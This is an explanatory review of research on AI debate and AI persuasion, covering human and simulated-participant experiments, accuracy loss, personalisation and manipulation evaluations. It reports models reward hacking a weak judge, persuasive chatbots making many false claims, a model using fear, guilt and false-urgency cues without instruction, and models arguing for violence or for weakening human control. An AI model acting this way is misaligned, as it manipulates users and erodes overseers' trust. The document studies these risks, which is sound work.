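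The human result is less impressive than the gain of 16 points suggests. There were two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50%, well above where the group started. After the debate, more than four in ten were still wrong. Combining several people's votes and giving some more weight did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was less reliable. In panels of similar AI judges, a minority that began with the right answer gave way more often than a minority that began with the wrong one. In more varied panels, minorities that began with the wrong answer gave way more often.

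*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) looks more favourable to AI judges. On disputed claims about COVID-19, models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the corresponding human judges. These figures measure the judges' accuracy, not how much the debate helped them, so they don't contradict the results of Carro and colleagues.

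All these experiments used debate to help a judge assess answers from models that had already been trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate during training, where the problem of misplaced approval begins. They trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge supplying the reward. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as in the loan contract example. When the same model also played a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was only about two percentage points higher with the critic (74.7% against 72.6%), but it kept that accuracy as training continued. This matters because developers who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

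The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early trials it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they acknowledge the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated error. They expect debate training without such restrictions would usually teach models to exploit the judge.

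## Experiments on how far AI conversations change minds

Ethicists, security specialists and alignment researchers all assume that AI systems can change people's minds. Researchers can test this by having an AI system try to persuade a randomly chosen group of participants and comparing that group's opinions with those of the other participants. Several teams have done this since 2025 with thousands of participants, and some have also compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders.

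### The design of a persuasion experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people that the government should cap rents. They recruit 2,000 adults, usually through a website that pays people to take part in studies, and ask each to rate their agreement with a rent cap from 0 to 100. They randomly assign half to a chatbot that argues for the cap. The other half form a control group and might chat with a model about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the policy again, and may rate it a third time weeks or months later. To compare the chatbot with people, the researchers add a third group who talk to a human persuader through the same chat window.

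If the chatbot group averages 58 afterwards and the control group averages 50, the attitude shift is 8 points. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, so in a large enough experiment the conversation is the only likely reason for the gap. The control group is necessary because people's answers can change just from thinking about a subject. If both groups began at 47, the chatbot group rose by 11 points, but 3 of those would probably have come without any persuasion.

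An average shift of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in ten moved by 80 while the rest didn't move. The average doesn't show how many people went from opposing the policy to supporting it, whether they would vote for it, or whether they would still favour it in a month. The chatbot could also have produced the shift with sound evidence or with lies, so measuring how much it persuaded people can't establish whether it manipulated anyone.

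The meaning of the figure also depends on the comparison group. The 8 points are the whole effect of talking to the chatbot if that group had no persuasive conversation. They would be the extra effect of conversation if the group read a leaflet making the same case, and the AI system's lead over the human baseline if the group talked to a human persuader. Researchers also have to track who leaves early, because if people who dislike the chatbot leave before the second rating, it will look more persuasive than it was.

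### What makes a model more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this design in three experiments with British adults. They report that 76,977 people took part and that 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but the conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Fewer than 4% dropped out after assignment, and the main results hardly changed when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original opinion.

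GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written; for GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. The researchers then examined why some conversations were more persuasive than others.

| Change | Average gain in attitude shift |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 points |
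| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 points |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a simple instruction to persuade | 2.3 points |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 points |

The first row is an estimate for models in general, and it fits some models better than others. Larger models were reliably more persuasive among open models that the researchers had given the same conversational training, but the researchers found no reliable effect of size among models that companies had trained in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are probably about the same size. That gap is larger than the 3.2 points that the researchers estimate a hundredfold increase in computing power would add. They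 attribute the difference between the versions to post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text, but they couldn't see what OpenAI had changed.

The researchers also tried two post-training methods to make models more persuasive. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive. The other method used a reward model, like those developers use to predict human ratings, to predict how far each possible reply would change the participant's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the attitude shift produced by a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The largest gain from post-training was 51%. Security specialists have reason to worry about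 this result, because people can run small open models on their own machines, where a company's safeguards don't apply.

Instructions to the model had effects of a similar size. The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's own views. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, producing an average shift of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction to be persuasive.

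The number of factual claims in a conversation seems to explain much of this. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and training changes that made models more persuasive usually also increased the number of claims. However, the researchers randomised the strategies, not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or organise its arguments better, which could account for some of the gain.

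### The loss of accuracy

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version of the model with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 of the messages, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so it is less certain that the automatic checks worked equally well for other models.

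By this measure, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when they followed the most persuasive strategy. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, and 78% of the time with other instructions. In one experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. The reward model that made open models more persuasive also lowered their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

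That last result bears on the alignment researchers' concern that training on approval can reward wrong answers. The reward model favoured replies that seemed likely to change people's minds, and some of those replies were wrong, although nobody had designed it to favour falsehoods. The loss of accuracy was small, but the opinions came from real people, unlike the ratings in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which language models played the users.

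False claims didn't seem to make the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told a large open model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They therefore think the errors are probably a by-product, since a model that tries to produce as many supporting facts as possible may run out of good ones.

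The researchers also estimated what happens when every choice favours persuasion. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, and measured an average shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study. Participants in them therefore received an average of six to seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one across the whole study, and about three times as many accurate claims as the study average.

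### Why studies of personalisation disagree

Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear will make AI systems persuasive, had little effect in experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in later experiments added nine details such as age, education and party. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point.

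Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a much larger effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). In their experiment, 900 people spent about ten minutes debating either GPT-4 or another participant on American social and political questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

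When GPT-4 had these details, participants had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side after the debate than when they debated a human who lacked them. For example, someone with a 50% chance of ending above a certain level of agreement after debating that human would have about a 64% chance after debating GPT-4 with the details. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which was not statistically significant. Having the details did not measurably help human opponents.

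Chance may account for part of the disagreement between the two studies. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and the 95% confidence interval for the 81% figure runs from 26% to 161%. The settings also differed. Salvi and colleagues told participants which side to defend, and in every condition except the one with the informed GPT-4, participants tended to become more attached to that side. GPT-4 also had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage. It couldn't supply many facts, so choosing an argument to suit its opponent may have mattered more. In the longer conversations that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied, a model could learn what mattered to people from their replies, so a personal profile may have added less. Neither team tested these explanations.

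*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) supports the smaller estimate. It found that messages tailored to individuals were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, which conflicts with the large advantage of conversation in the British experiments. At present, the evidence for large gains from personal data rests mainly on one modest experiment. If the smaller estimate is right, someone trying to influence a population could do nearly as well without collecting data on its members.

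### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

People may change their minds more easily about a policy they have hardly considered than about a presidential candidate. Hause Lin and colleagues studied persuasion about candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). About two months before the 2024 American election, they recruited 2,306 citizens, asked whether they were likely to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the researchers instructed the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the participant's views.

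A chatbot that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website that reported these figures, the effect on Trump voters was about four times that of political advertisements that researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their national elections in 2025, chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by about 10 points.

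David Rand, a senior author of the study, told the news agency AFP that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. He added that intentions are not votes. According to Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper that carried the AFP report, a third of the American effect remained after a month. That is 1.3 of the original 3.9 points, which could matter in a very close election but is a small change in any one person's opinion.

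The American effects may have been smaller because voters had already heard so much about Trump and Harris. The experiments can't establish this, since the countries, candidates and dates all differed.

Participants knew in advance that an AI system would try to persuade them, according to the publisher's summary at Nature Asia (2025). It is therefore uncertain how the results would carry over to a real campaign, but they show that a chatbot can influence people without hiding what it is doing. In an experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased.

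Facts were again important, and chatbots told not to use them were far less persuasive. Most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones, even though the chatbots had been told to be truthful. Rand thinks the models reproduced a difference in their training data, because other studies have found right-leaning material on the internet to be less accurate on average. A campaign could therefore spread false claims through a chatbot even if it had told the chatbot not to.

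### AI systems against champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems persuade better than people, a question the British and election results above leave open. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The researchers used models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and told the models to persuade by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier study.

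Besides ordinary members of the public, the researchers recruited strong human opponents, including the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions by vote, received about eight hours' pay for research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

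| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their attitude shift | The AI systems' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of research and some practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
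| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the questions | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI systems averaged almost 13 points, and slightly more in the separate experiment where they outperformed coached debaters. No individual human beat the AI average by more than chance would explain. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the human group.

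A coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had changed someone's opinion, and read what the system would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their 1-point improvement was not statistically significant.

Limiting the AI systems' speed and message length had a much larger effect. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the systems to roughly the debaters' speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The restricted systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants rated their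 arguments as weaker and felt that they had learned less, but found the systems more human.

This is good evidence that the AI systems owed their advantage to how much they could write. It doesn't quite show that they and the debaters were equally persuasive word for word, because the slower systems still wrote more in total. They kept people talking for 6.4 exchanges on average, against 4.7 for the coached debaters. The chat rules also made the human persuaders slower than they might be elsewhere, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. The ban on pasting made sense because someone could have pasted in a chatbot's answer, but a campaign worker with a file of ready-made replies might do better.

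In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI system an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers' figure is uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence), so the ratio could be much higher or lower. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain. Giving away part of a small bonus is also easier than signing up for a monthly donation, and the canvassers, who normally persuade people by talking, had to type.

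Most of the change in opinion later disappeared. In September 2026 the researchers again questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

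In the earlier British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two results fit a gradual decline, although the models and questions differed. A single conversation with an AI system seems to have a large effect for an hour and a small one for months. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, though people who use chatbots every day could have many of them.

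### Why earlier studies found AI systems and people about equal

*AI out-persuades expert humans* seems to contradict a review published a few months earlier. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between language models and people. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, so that studies using different scales could be compared. The average was 0.02 in favour of the models, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the average would be half a point and the top of the interval 2.3 points. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems led ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points.

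An older review by Huang and Wang reached a similar answer. It combined 121 experiments involving 53,977 people and, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found AI and human communicators equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour. AI did better than people at changing behaviour through one-way messages, but not in two-way exchanges.

Weak human opponents can't explain the newer result, since the researchers chose some of the strongest persuaders they could find. The format of the earlier experiments probably explains more. Hölbling and colleagues drew 12 comparisons from their seven studies, and seven of these involved a single written message. Five of those messages came from models in the GPT-3 family and were under 200 words. When both sides write one short text in advance, an AI system gains nothing from being able to produce 300 words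 in a second. The debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, which are also in the review, gave GPT-4 little room to use that ability. In the 2026 experiments, AI systems limited to a human's speed and message length did no better than trained debaters, so the older and newer results are more consistent than they look.

Conversation can't be the whole explanation, because five of the 12 comparisons involved conversations. When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed format by itself, it made no significant difference. When they analyzed format, model and subject together, the models did much better in conversations than in single messages, but they warn that 12 results are too few for such a complex analysis. Newer models and better instructions probably contributed too. The seven studies' results also varied far more than chance would produce, so the near-zero average combines cases in which the models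 did better with others in which they did worse.

### Whether many facts, some of them false, amount to manipulation

Suppose the borrower asks a chatbot about the loan, and its reply makes 22 factual claims, six or seven of them wrong. The chatbot doesn't frighten or flatter her, and she knows it is designed to get her to sign. El-Sayed and colleagues would still have grounds to call the answer manipulative, because it misrepresents information and is likely to make her decision worse.

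One can object that the chatbot is persuading the borrower with reasons and merely gets some of them wrong. The experiments give this objection some support, since models that made more things up were no more persuasive. Rand told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*), "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". If false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, the borrower might have signed even if the chatbot had made only true claims.

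Persuasion in the narrow sense requires reasons that people can inspect and reject, and participants in these experiments were bad at telling which claims to reject. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked them whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. Their answers barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were false (0.05). False claims also contributed as much as true ones to people's sense that they had learned something. With 37 claims in a conversation of about fifteen minutes, few people could have checked more than one or two.

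Whether it is manipulative to persuade people with a large number of claims depends on why it works, and the researchers list several possible reasons. Each claim might add a little weight to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Both would be respectable ways of changing someone's mind, provided the claims were true. But people might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. A system that relied on this would exploit a mental shortcut, which El-Sayed and colleagues count as manipulation even if every claim is correct. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

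Rand points out in an article on AIhub that true claims can also mislead if they all support one side. This applies to every persuader in these experiments, because each had to defend a position. Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic persuasion works as it should only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A chatbot that gives 37 reasons for a rent cap and none against it doesn't offer that, but an ordinary political leaflet doesn't either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that it is fair to compare AI persuasion with whatever persuasion people would otherwise have met. Some of their models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

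On Klenk's account, manipulation is influencing people without caring whether they have good reasons for what they decide. By this standard the reward model was manipulative, because it chose replies only for their likely effect on opinions. It is harder to say this of a model that argues from evidence and sometimes makes mistakes. The case against its operator is clearer, because a company that knows a third of its chatbot's claims are false and keeps using it is at least indifferent to whether its customers have good reasons for their decisions.

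In a further experiment, researchers could tell participants afterwards which claims had been false and ask for their opinion again. If people returned to their original view, the false claims must have helped persuade them. If they kept their new opinion but couldn't name an accurate claim that supported it, the number of claims had probably persuaded them more than the content.

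## Tests for manipulative behaviour by Google DeepMind and others

Researchers cannot tell from a change in attitude alone whether a chatbot explained the interest on a loan or talked about ruined families. To detect manipulation, they also have to read what the chatbot wrote and count the manipulative techniques, which measures its manipulative propensity. They have to vary the instructions, because a model that frightens people only on request poses a different problem from one that does so whenever it is trying to persuade them. They also need to check whether people act on their new opinions, because changing a rating has no consequences for participants.

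*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, combines these measurements. It covers only the company's own Gemini 3 Pro, so the results may not hold for other models.

### Nine experiments with 10,101 people

The researchers ran separate experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an initial opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then gave their opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three sources of information:

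- **Manipulation instructions:** a chatbot with a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.
- **Goal only:** a chatbot with a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. It also had orders not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **Cards:** a set of short texts to turn over, with no AI involved.

The cards also favoured one side, so the experiments measure only what a chatbot adds to a biased leaflet.

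In the policy experiments, people considered national issues such as police use of live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

If the chatbot or cards opposed a person's initial view, the researchers checked whether that person ended up on the other side of 50. If the chatbot or cards agreed with the person, they checked whether the opinion moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. These measures are crude, since someone who moved from 49 to 51 counted as having changed sides but someone who moved from 5 to 45 didn't.

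Participants could then sign a petition or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. They could also give part of a bonus to a campaign group, invest it in their chosen funds, or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

The table shows percentages calculated from the published counts. The figures for changing sides include only people whose initial view the source opposed.

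| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Manipulation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: offered a donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy, both chatbots changed more minds than the cards and won more petition signatures, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. In finance, both changed minds and got more people to risk their bonus. In health, only the chatbot instructed to manipulate changed significantly more minds than the cards, and neither chatbot had a clear effect on what people did.

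The researchers conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but that ranking depends partly on the cards. The health cards, which supposedly quoted reviews from a focus group, strengthened the opinions of 58% of people who were neutral or already leaned towards the recommended supplement. The finance cards, which gave analysts' views, did so for only 17%. When instructed to manipulate, the chatbot reached 59% in health and 49% in finance. It therefore strengthened a larger share of people's opinions in health, but its advantage over the cards was much greater in finance.

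Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in 5 of 12. For example, Indians were more likely to commit money on policy and health, although their opinions strengthened less often. These comparisons don't establish that people in one country are more susceptible to AI, because they combine all three sources of information, including the cards, and because the policies and funds differed between countries. But the results suggest that a company shouldn't assume a test on Americans will predict how Indians respond.

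### How the researchers detected manipulative cues

The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues, which they selected from the 2024 list by El-Sayed and colleagues with the help of outside experts. The cues are:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- disparaging or unfairly blaming another group
- making people doubt their own perception
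- making people doubt those around them, or institutions such as the news media

When the lender's chatbot exploited the borrower's anxiety, a single message could have scored on fear, guilt and urgency. But the list has no cue for an ordinary false statement, so a chatbot that calmly misquoted the cost of a policy could score zero, even though Google DeepMind's own definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information.

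Another language model judged whether each response in the policy conversations contained any of the cues. The researchers used it only for these conversations because they had checked its accuracy only on that subject. On examples that experts considered clear, it was right 94.8% of the time.

The judge did much worse on a harder set of responses that an earlier version of it had flagged, agreeing with human raters only 57.3% of the time. Experts then reviewed a small number of these cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with the ordinary raters. The researchers note that the judge was closer to the experts than the ordinary raters were. But 0.15 is still very low, which suggests that nobody has a reliable way to decide when a warning about a real danger becomes an appeal to fear.

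The judge is probably good enough to compare one set of instructions with another. In simulated conversations where the model's only task was to help someone decide, the judge found manipulative cues in 1.9% of responses, so it rarely mistakes ordinary text for manipulation.

In the conversations with people, the chatbot used a manipulative cue in 30.3% of its responses when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. The lower figure is in some ways more worrying, because nobody had asked for manipulation. It also understates how many people would encounter a cue, since each conversation included at least five exchanges. If the cues were spread randomly across responses, about 37% of five-response conversations would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, because cues are likely to cluster in some conversations.

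### Whether more cues meant more success

On policy questions, instructing the model to manipulate people more than tripled the share of its responses that contained manipulative cues, but made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. For example, 49% of people changed sides when the model had those instructions, compared with 46% when it did not.

The same instructions did make the chatbot more persuasive on finance and health. In finance, they raised the share of people whose opinions strengthened from 42% to 49%. In health, they raised it from 50% to 59%, and the share who changed sides from 41% to 55%. However, the researchers didn't count cues in those conversations, so they can't say whether the cues were responsible. The goal-only chatbot was also told to avoid deception, which may have made it less persuasive. Participants found the health chatbots repetitive and not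 very knowledgeable. The researchers suspect that safety training on medical subjects made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions.

The results for individual cues are mixed too. On policy, people were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't adjust them for the number of comparisons. A chatbot may appeal to fear because someone is resisting, in which case the appeal would seem ineffective even if it helped slightly.

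A test that only counts cues therefore can't predict how many people a model will influence. A model trained to avoid all eight cues might treat people with more respect and still change nearly as many minds. The count is still useful for measuring process harm, which can occur even when manipulation fails. Users' impressions would be a poor substitute, because participants rated the two policy chatbots almost equally helpful (4.24 out of 5 with manipulation instructions and 4.25 without) and only slightly differently for balance (3.50 and 3.70).

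Measuring how often people change their minds doesn't show whether manipulation caused the change. The researchers call this measure persuasive efficacy, not manipulative efficacy, because the conversations mixed manipulative cues with ordinary arguments. To isolate the effect of the cues, they would have to present the same arguments with and without the cues. Their outcome measure also doesn't capture real harm, since participants who put more into a risky fund were investing imaginary money. The researchers accept this limit because it would be unethical to cause participants real harm.

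### Tests in which one model persuades another

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so many tests use a simulated participant, a language model that plays the person being persuaded. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models this way. The models' success rates at reversing an opinion ranged from 82.2% to 98.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rates.

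In these tests, the same language model played the "voter" for every persuader, so the results don't measure persuasion of people. Any movement in the intended direction counted as success, however small, and the success rates don't subtract changes that would have happened without persuasion.

The laboratory had already tried a similar test on people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier version of the report, describes conversations between AI models and 8,913 participants about nine subjects, including nuclear energy and animal testing. Success rates ranged from 41.1% to 63.1%, and the average shift was between 1.83 and 2.36 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The simulated voter in the 2026 test shifted by an average of between 2.69 and 5.21 points. The 2026 test used newer models, which may be more persuasive, so the difference doesn't show exactly how much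 easier a simulated voter is to persuade. People also sometimes moved away from the model's position, which the simulated voter seldom did. Even the most successful model in the 2025 test pushed about 15% of people further from its position, and the least successful pushed away about 28%.

Liu and colleagues think language models are too compliant because developers train them to please users. They used records of how people respond to persuasion to train two small models to resist it. Eight AI persuaders moved the larger model by an average of 3.29 points before this training and 1.68 points after it. The persuaders were the same both times, so a success rate from such a test depends heavily on the target.

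A model's ability to persuade other models also depends on the task, so one number can't describe it, let alone the model's ability to persuade people. When the models tried to influence votes instead of opinions, ByteDance's Doubao model rose from last place (82.2%) to first (94.4%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.8% to 77.4%.

### Counting attempts instead of successes

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measure whether a model attempts to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval instructs the model to convince a user of a claim, then records whether it tries, refuses, or replies without trying. They argue that a failed attempt still matters because the same message might work on someone more vulnerable.

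The test covers 600 claims, with 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, the weakening of human control over AI, and acts that almost everyone considers wrong, such as murder and torture. GPT-4o plays a user who starts out disagreeing with the claim, and also judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. A separate model identifies refusals.

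Every model argued for the harmless claims. GPT-4o tried to argue for 59 of the 100 claims in the murder and torture category, while Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for about 30%. Yet GPT-4o refused every direct request for help with the same acts, so its safeguards against assisting violence evidently didn't extend to arguing for it. Only three models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, o3 and o4-mini, refused any requests to argue for weakening human control. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

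The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of messages. Kowal and colleagues didn't ask it to grade how hard a model was trying, because it did barely better than chance on a 100-level scale. To check whether the results depended on the choice of judge or simulated user, they tried five judges and two simulated users. GPT-4o's attempt rate in the most serious category stayed between 56% and 74%.

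This consistency is an advantage over the Shanghai test. The simulated user only has to keep the conversation going, and any change in its opinion doesn't affect the score. But the test measures persuasion in the wide sense, so a calm argument for a conspiracy theory counts the same as a threat or a lie. Because the model is instructed to persuade, the test is most useful to security specialists, who want to know whether a model would refuse to work for a propagandist. Alignment researchers learn less from it, since a model that argues against human control on request may never do so unprompted. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

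### Whether simulated participants respond as people do

Simulated participants save much time. The Attempt to Persuade Eval takes about ten minutes to run on a commercial model. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), a thesis, required more than 135,000 persuasion attempts per model, which would have been impossible with human volunteers. It also used targeted propaganda, which would have been hard to justify showing to people. The thesis defends using simulated participants on the grounds that language models absorb patterns of human reasoning from human writing. This is a reason to expect them to respond somewhat as people do, but only a comparison with people can establish how closely.

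Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made this comparison person by person in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after showing them three Reddit comments on each subject. Six language models then each simulated every participant, using that person's demographic details, personality traits and initial opinion.

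Five of the six models showed no significant overall lean, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. GPT-5 Mini's average answer was 0.01 points from the human average on a five-point scale, yet its answers for individual people were off by an average of 0.82 points. The models changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and most of them chose neutral answers too often. They were also poor at predicting which comments people would find convincing.

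When the models had to guess a person's initial opinion, they failed to reproduce people's final opinions at all. Adding demographic and personality details didn't reliably help. This matters for tests that use invented participants, because a plausible description of a person, such as a 45-year-old teacher, can't replace information about a real person's opinions.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after each message in a conversation with an AI persuader. About half barely changed their views, while the rest shifted substantially early on and then moved partway back.

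The researchers then tried a deliberately useless persuader on simulated participants, one that only repeated in every message that the claim was true, or that it was false. Ordinary language models playing the participant moved more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the simulated participant by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5 moved it by less than one. The researchers didn't try it on people, but it is hard to believe that many would respond this way.

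The choice of simulated participant also changed how the persuaders ranked. Moore and colleagues compared the useless persuader with five advanced models. It came second out of six when an ordinary language model played the participant, but last with the team's own simulator, which tracks several connected beliefs and adjusts them by a fixed rule after each argument. A company that relied on the ordinary simulation could conclude that repeating one sentence is more persuasive than most of the best models available.

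The new simulator looks better than the ordinary simulation, but the evidence is limited. It scored 81 out of 100 for human likeness, against 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary simulation, but another language model did the scoring. It was only marginally more accurate than the ordinary simulation at predicting people's actual changes of opinion. The researchers call their findings provisional.

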